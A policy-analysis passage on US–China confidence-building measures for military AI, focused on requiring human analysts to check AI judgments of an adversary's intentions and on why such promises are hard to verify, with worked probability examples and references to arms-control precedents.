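Under a disclosure commitment, Washington might tell Beijing that a named analyst checks every AI judgment of Chinese intentions before the president's advisers see it. Chinese leaders would then have less reason to fear that a model's mistake had put American forces on alert. The disclosure should leave out how long the check takes and which outputs are not checked. If Beijing knew that nobody had to check a model's ship counts, for example, it would know where to plant false data. The United States already publishes Directive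 3000.09, so disclosing rules on AI advice would extend an existing practice. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the description.

The new channel seems meant for a commitment to give notice of incidents, and the value of that commitment depends on what counts as an incident. In the earlier example of a Chinese battery that fires on a Japanese freighter, a quick call from Beijing saying that software had misidentified the ship could prevent retaliation. But American operators had corrupted that software, so an honest exchange would require Washington to admit sabotage. Governments are more likely to report their own accidents than their own attacks. They may also hesitate to report bad advice. If a false forecast had led a president to send bombers to Guam, telling Beijing about the error would calm the crisis but also reveal that the American model was easy to fool.

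A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a narrower model. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, even if it couldn't yet explain the cause. An AI agreement could require notice when a system's error has moved forces or fired a weapon, and leave the technical explanation for later.

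A general limit, such as the example rule, would address the danger most directly if both governments adopted it. In a long blockade, each side would be less likely to act on a false judgment about the other. But the governments would have to agree on what counts as a judgment of intentions, and neither could easily see whether the other was complying. In a missile warning, the United States might also give up a useful judgment while Xi kept his. The United States would benefit from the rule in a blockade even without China's agreement, so postponing the American rule until Beijing signs makes little sense. A reciprocal version could start with long crises and leave missile warnings for later talks.

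### Proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

American and Chinese experts have discussed such commitments since October 2019 in the unofficial dialogue that also produced the two glossaries. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson suggests that the governments first agree on how to set priorities. They could rank dangers by probability and seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon a technology will be ready for use. AI advice would rank high on the last measure, because the CIA has already produced a report with no human author.

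Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, thinks a verifiable agreement would be hard to reach, because the same software can serve civilian and military networks and an outsider can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. He therefore proposes modest measures that he thinks neither government would regret, including a shared classification of failures and incidents, an exchange of testing principles without the code, and notice of exercises that use AI. He would also require a human to authorise any use of weapons during routine encounters between American and Chinese forces.

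Two of Kahl's proposals matter particularly for leaders. He wants both governments to promise not to use AI to imitate or manipulate official communications, and to agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text message is genuine. Without that, an incident channel could carry a fake warning. He also wants to add to the 2024 statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. Unlike the 2024 statement, this would require each side to give up something it might want to do. A commander who fears that a system has been compromised could recommend an immediate strike, and the promise would reduce that fear.

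Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants "red lines" that put some categories of military AI off limits, along with notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations. He also sees the weakness in the official wording, writing that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems is "often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight" and that governments should be able to demonstrate that their control is real. The example rule rests on similar reasoning.

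But Sun would apply strict human control mainly to nuclear command and to identifying targets for lethal attacks. He would gradually loosen it for some intelligence and logistics systems, provided they were reliable and people could trace their output afterwards, because such systems do not directly cause deaths. Those systems could include software that estimates whether an American fleet is preparing to attack. Kahl's proposals have the same gap, since none of them requires anyone to check an AI system's judgment before a leader reads it. An American negotiator who wants a limit on AI advice would have to add it to both Sun's and Kahl's proposals.

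### What governments have tried since 2021

Most of these steps are confidence-building measures, voluntary actions that reduce misunderstanding without proving that anyone is complying. In *AI and International Stability*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) argued that such measures could help rivals reduce the risk of accidental war while still competing and without first agreeing on a treaty. They proposed public standards for testing, talks between militaries, a promise of human control over nuclear launch, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

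Governments have since tried parts of this programme. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed but China did not. The final version dropped an earlier sentence on human control of actions "informing" nuclear decisions. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement six months later. The September 2026 channel comes closest to the proposed incidents agreement.

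Horowitz and Scharre modelled that agreement on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet ships followed rules about manoeuvring near each other. The two navies also met every year to go over what had gone wrong. The new channel has no published rules of behaviour, and it isn't clear who would answer it. A telephone link is of little use if one side won't pick up, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular meetings about minor AI failures would give officials practice before a serious one, and would show whether Beijing was willing to use the channel.

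No public evidence shows that any of these AI measures has prevented a crisis, though a success might leave no visible sign. The measures should therefore require little of either country, but the lack of evidence is hardly a reason to abandon them.

### What each side suspects

American sceptics fear that China gains from vague promises. In their view, Beijing can pledge "human control" without giving anything up, look responsible and gain an argument against American restrictions on technology. American officials, lawyers and journalists might then hold Washington to a strict reading of the pledge, while nobody in China could do the same to Xi. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* makes a related point about diplomacy in general, interpreting Xi's talk of "strategic stability" after the May 2026 summit as partly an attempt to gain time and to forestall tariffs and export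 controls. China can also use talks as leverage, as it did in July 2024 when it suspended arms control discussions in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

A little algebra shows when this objection is sound. Let *V* be the value to the United States if China keeps its promise, *W* the harm if only the United States does, *q* the chance that China keeps it, and *R* whatever Washington gives China in exchange. The deal is worth making if

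*qV* − (1 − *q*)*W* > *R*

Suppose *V* is 10, *W* is 1 and *q* is 30 per cent. The left side is 2.3, so the promise is worth a small concession even though China will probably break it. If the wording is so vague that *V* is only 1, the left side falls to −0.4, and Washington should refuse the deal even if it concedes nothing in return. But for human launch authority, *W* is about zero, so the promise is worth having at any *q* as long as Washington concedes nothing for it.

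So far, Washington doesn't appear to have given up much. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Trump also rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The sceptics' argument would be much stronger against a deal that gave China access to chips in return for a sentence about human control.

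Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. But a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

A Chinese negotiator could also object that Washington offers only what it has already decided to do. American policy had long reserved nuclear launch for the president, so the United States gave up nothing when Biden affirmed that policy in 2024. Washington has declined a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which is the nuclear promise Beijing most often asks for and one that would restrict American plans. The objection describes the bargain fairly, but a promise that confirms existing policy can still be useful if the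 other side was unsure what the policy was. China also gave up little in 2024.

Washington could answer the complaint by offering a small concession. One option is Kahl's proposed promise not to use AI against nuclear command systems, which would rule out an operation that American planners might want. Another is to adopt the example rule and tell Beijing about it. The rule would change what an American president reads, and no current public policy requires that change.

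## Verifying limits on AI advice inside a rival government

If Xi accepted a version of the example rule, American officials would want to verify that his staff followed it, which would be very hard. Recent research on verifying AI agreements deals mostly with how states train large models, and hardly at all with what a leader's aides read before a meeting.

Even the simpler promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is hard to verify, and Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) says there is "no simple way to verify" it. In November 2025, Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* suggested that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, found no active talks among the major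 nuclear states on how to carry out or enforce the principle. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September could take up the subject.

### Why this is harder than counting missiles

Missiles are large, and inspectors can measure them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable physical measurement exists for AI that experts on both sides would accept.

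AI advice leaves very little trace outside the government offices where it is used. Suppose one of Xi's aides asks a model about an American convoy, reads in the answer that Washington is bluffing, and repeats this at a meeting. The only physical sign may be a few seconds of work on a server that does thousands of other jobs.

The rule lets the same model summarise cables and count ships without a check, but requires one when it judges intentions. A summary can turn into a judgment within a sentence, as in "the carrier left port on Tuesday, apparently to deter us". An inspector would have to read what the model wrote to verify compliance, because confirming that it was running would not show which kind of work it was doing.

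An analyst's signature doesn't prove compliance either. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, warns that people may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgment. An analyst could then sign in good faith without having checked the advice properly. As a result, Beijing and Washington might not know whether even their own rules were working.

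Finally, inspection would expose how a state decides. To confirm that an analyst checked a judgment, an inspector would have to see the judgment, the sources behind it and when the analyst signed it. These would show a rival what the state's leaders worry about, where they get their information and how quickly they act on it. No government is likely to let its main adversary read its leader's briefing papers to prove that it is following the limits.

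### What works for training and data centres

The prospects for verification are much better with agreements about training large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, with one recording the data that passes between chips and the other recording physical signs such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper concludes that states could eventually be confident in the results, although the hardware methods still need a lot of research.

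That conclusion applies to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was similarly hopeful about verifying limits on AI development at that scale, finding that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed.

Smaller projects are much easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure facilities by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match their computing power. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot if nobody has tried to conceal it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten also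 estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips may be unaccounted for.

Random inspections can compensate for this when a cheater needs many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could hide a cluster of 16 chips. A secret training run would need about 130 such clusters, so fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An AI adviser for a leader's staff might need only one cluster. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it among 235,000 sites, inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of them, and finding the cluster would not show that it was being used in violation of the limits.

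| | Training a leading model | Advising a leader's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Thousands of chips for months | A few servers |
| Signs visible from outside | Heavy power use and large cooling plants | Nothing distinctive |
| People who would know | Hundreds | Perhaps a dozen |
| What a verifier has to establish | What the chips computed | What a person did with the text |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing how people use models after training, from limiting customers' requests to filtering a model's answers. Fifteen rely on technology that is already in commercial use. But against a state determined to evade them, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 inadequate and three partly effective. Most of them depend on the company that runs the model, and a Chinese government office running a Chinese model on its own servers would have no outside company to restrict or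 report it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing verification technology. That is a reasonable hope for a data centre, where the owner can let inspectors see the machines and still protect most secrets, but neither government would give inspectors access to its leader's office.

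### Declarations and joint exercises

The easiest method is for the governments to declare their rules and exchange written procedures. A declaration shows what a government is willing to say in public, and it gives its officials a text to cite when a colleague wants to skip the check. It reveals little unless it is detailed, and the details may show the rival which AI outputs nobody checks. Officials can easily evade it by writing one procedure and following another.

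An American declaration shows how little an outsider can learn this way. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration reported in May 2026, before a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In June, Trump rescinded Memorandum 25, which contained a similar clause. A Chinese official reading the May report can't tell what the human does, or whether rescinding the memorandum changed anything in practice.

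Joint exercises would give somewhat better evidence. An American and a Chinese staff could each handle the same invented crisis with an AI adviser while observers from the other side watched. The organisers could plant an unsupported forecast in each staff's memo and see whether the analyst removed it. This would show whether each staff knew the procedure and could carry it out under pressure.

The observers would also learn how fast the other staff works and what kind of evidence persuades it, so both governments would be tempted to send people and software they didn't mind exposing. A staff could follow the rule during the exercise and ignore it the following week. Exercises are therefore better at revealing that a government isn't following the rule than at confirming that it is. If the Chinese analysts didn't know how to trace a model's claim to its sources, for example, Washington would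 learn that they weren't using the procedure in practice.

### Inspection and technical proof

Governments could also let inspectors examine selected systems. Under START I, a treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). For AI advice, inspectors might visit the server that delivers memos to Xi's advisers. They would confirm that the software withholds any judgment of intentions until an analyst signs it, then review a sample of the records.

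The records would reveal which questions the leaders ask and when. Confidential computing might reduce this problem. Its hardware runs an agreed program on secret data and releases only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the technique in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. A similar program could check a month of memos and report only whether every judgment marked as coming from a model was signed before delivery. This would be the closest equivalent to the neutron detector, because it would check one fact and disclose little else.

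Current versions of confidential computing can probably be hacked, however, and the program would have access only to the memos that the government gave it. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheater will look for that part. For AI advice, the weakest part is any undeclared computer, so an aide with a second laptop could evade the whole arrangement.

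Technical methods can establish which model produced an answer and on what hardware. One approach has the chip sign a statement about the software it is running. Another attaches a mathematical proof to the answer, so that a verifier can check the computation without repeating it. Such proofs used to be far too slow for language models. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adds about 1 per cent to the operator's computing time for LLaMA2, an older model from Meta. Ansari still considers zero-knowledge proofs, a well-known family of these methods, too slow for the largest models.

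These methods might be useful after an accident. If a false forecast led Beijing to put its missile forces on alert, Chinese officials could prove that a particular model had produced the forecast. They would also have to prove when, because otherwise they could have generated a convenient forecast afterwards. Washington would learn from the proof which model Beijing uses, and probably what the staff had asked it.

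But a proof about one answer can't show that there wasn't another. An aide could get a certified answer from the declared model, ignore it, and give Xi an answer from a different one. The proof also wouldn't show whether an analyst had read the sources. And a chip's signature is convincing only if both governments trust the manufacturer. Each would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware.

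### Intelligence and informants

Unlike the other methods, intelligence collection doesn't need the rival's consent. An intercepted memo could show that an unsigned judgment had reached Xi, which would be direct evidence of a violation.

The evidence is awkward to use. If American diplomats quoted the memo to their Chinese counterparts, Beijing would learn which network to secure, so Washington might know about a violation and say nothing. Chinese officials could also avoid interception by relaying judgments by word of mouth, or mislead the Americans by leaving a false memo where they would find it.

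Arms-control treaties have often protected the collection of evidence. Several forbid the parties to interfere with the satellites and other national means that each uses to check on the other. No government would make a similar promise to let spies into its leader's office. An intrusion there could also make a crisis worse if the government being spied on mistook it for sabotage.

Informants could report things that no record shows, such as an analyst signing every judgment without reading it. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reporting and regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers. These ideas make the most sense for large projects such as GPT-4, where OpenAI's paper lists 287 contributors, and Gemini, where Google's lists 1,254.

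The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 94 per cent if 287 people know, but only about 8 per cent if the violation is known only to eight aides around a leader. The team expects methods based on staff to be weak when only a few people are involved.

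An aide who knew how Xi's memos are checked would also know their contents. Any government would regard private meetings between such an aide and foreign verifiers as espionage. A government could also make these aides less likely to report to verifiers by keeping their number small, choosing loyal people and watching them closely.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is cheating, and they have a check that flags 40 per cent of cheaters and 10 per cent of governments that comply. Out of 100 such governments, 30 would be cheating. The check would flag 12 of them, along with 7 of the 70 that comply. Of the 81 governments with a clean result, 18 would be cheating. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of cheating from 30 per cent only to about 22 per cent, while a flag raises it to about 63 per cent.

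In general, if *p* is the chance of cheating before the check, *d* the share of cheaters it flags and *f* the share of compliers it flags, the chance of cheating after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

and after a flag it is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Trusting a clean result mainly requires a check that misses few violations, and trusting a reported violation mainly requires a check that produces few false alarms.

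| Cheaters flagged | Compliers flagged | Chance of cheating after a clean result | Chance of cheating after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 40% | 1% | 21% | 94% |
| 89% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| 88% | 2% | 5% | 95% |

The check would have to catch nearly nine in ten cheaters to get the chance of cheating down to 5 per cent. That may be possible for a large data centre, but no combination of the six methods seems likely to come close for a few aides using a laptop.

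Repeating a weak check helps less than one might expect. If the checks were independent, six clean results in a row would lower the chance of cheating to about 4 per cent. But a government that complied would pass all six only 53 per cent of the time, so almost half of honest governments would face at least one false accusation. The checks also wouldn't be independent, because inspectors who missed an undeclared laptop the first time would probably miss it the sixth time.

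A check too weak to reassure Washington might still deter Beijing. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives the usual condition that a rational state cheats only when the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, a penalty more than one and a half times the gain should deter cheating. False alarms weaken this deterrent, because a government that may be penalised anyway has less reason to comply. If governments that comply are still penalised 10 per cent of the time, the penalty must be more than twice the gain.

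However, a president might hesitate to impose a serious penalty on China over a flag that is wrong more than a third of the time. If Chinese leaders expected that hesitation, the threat of a penalty would deter them even less.

Whether the result of the check matters depends on the promise. In the earlier example, the United States gained 10 points from Chinese compliance and lost 1 by keeping the promise alone. If it gives China nothing in return, such a promise is worth having unless the chance of cheating exceeds 91 per cent, so even a flag, which puts the chance at 63 per cent, wouldn't change the decision. If keeping the promise alone would lose 90 points, the limit is 10 per cent, and even a clean result wouldn't be good enough, because it leaves a 22 per cent chance of cheating. The check is useful only for promises that become bad deals between a 22 and a 63 per cent chance of cheating.

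### Two agreements without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it.

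The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet programme and defected to Britain in 1989. He described a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and had been growing for about 15 years. Because so many people kept the secret for that long, it is probably too optimistic to assume that each person in a closed political system has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation each year.

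The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the model for Horowitz and Scharre's proposed AI agreement, had no inspectors either. Horowitz and Scharre count it among the successes that led to later confidence-building measures. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, but the agreement survived.

The naval agreement needed no inspectors because a captain who broke it by sailing too close did so in full view of the other crew. He also endangered his own ship for little gain. The Soviet biological programme, by contrast, was hidden in laboratories, many of which also did legitimate research, and Soviet leaders evidently believed it gave them something valuable.

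Another visible rule is the one against using firearms on the disputed border between China and India. Horowitz and Scharre say that the two countries' border agreements failed to prevent the clashes of 2020, but that both sides generally avoided firearms, which probably kept deaths down. Soldiers can hear gunshots, so neither army needed inspectors to know whether the other was following the rule.

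Violations of a promise to check AI advice would be almost impossible to detect, as with the biological weapons treaty. But breaking the promise may hurt the violator, as with the naval agreement, because unchecked AI judgments can mislead whoever relies on them. Chinese leaders might therefore keep the promise out of self-interest, though Washington would have no good way to tell whether they had.

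### Promises that are safe without verification

None of these methods comes close to proving compliance, so the sensible alternative is to choose promises that China could break without doing much damage. One way to identify them is to estimate how much China would gain from a violation, but its behaviour would depend on its own estimate of the gain, which Americans could misjudge. Many American officials thought biological weapons had little military value, yet the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme despite the treaty banning them. Xi may likewise value unchecked AI advice more than Americans expect.

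A safer test is how much worse off the United States would be if China cheated from the first day. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but it didn't leave the United States at a serious military disadvantage, because American security never depended on Soviet compliance. By this test, the United States could safely promise to follow the example rule during a long blockade, but not during a missile warning. In a blockade, the American check would catch American mistakes even if Xi's aides ignored their version.

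Even a promise that passes this test can do harm if people rely on it. Suppose American officials assume that Chinese analysts check every AI judgment before Xi's advisers see it. If China then puts its missile forces on alert, those officials may conclude that China's leaders have carefully decided to prepare for war, when the leaders have believed a model's false forecast. American staffs should therefore plan for the possibility that China will break the promise, and keep asking whether an AI error could explain what they see.

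Saltini and Pan propose that the two governments agree on a result, so that neither has to inspect the other's procedures. Each might promise, for example, to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year, and decide for itself how to do so. This would allow for differences between the two countries' systems, and it could make each government examine its own more carefully. But neither could check the other's estimate. Even if the true risk were one in 1,000 per year, there would be a 99 per cent chance of no accident in ten years.

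Some useful promises are easy to check because the other side can see when they are broken. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration adapting nuclear risk reduction for the AI era* recommends testing hotlines regularly and creating new ones for AI incidents, which governments can do without a comprehensive treaty. If Beijing promises to answer a hotline, Washington can check by calling. A promise to report any AI error that fires a weapon is also partly checkable, because the other side will often see the damage and can ask why no report came.

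The European Leadership Network also says that leaders must at least know when an assessment came from an AI and be able to challenge it. China could promise to ensure this and break the promise without anyone noticing. But an American president would benefit from having AI assessments labeled whatever Xi's advisers do, so Washington doesn't need to wait until it can verify China's compliance.
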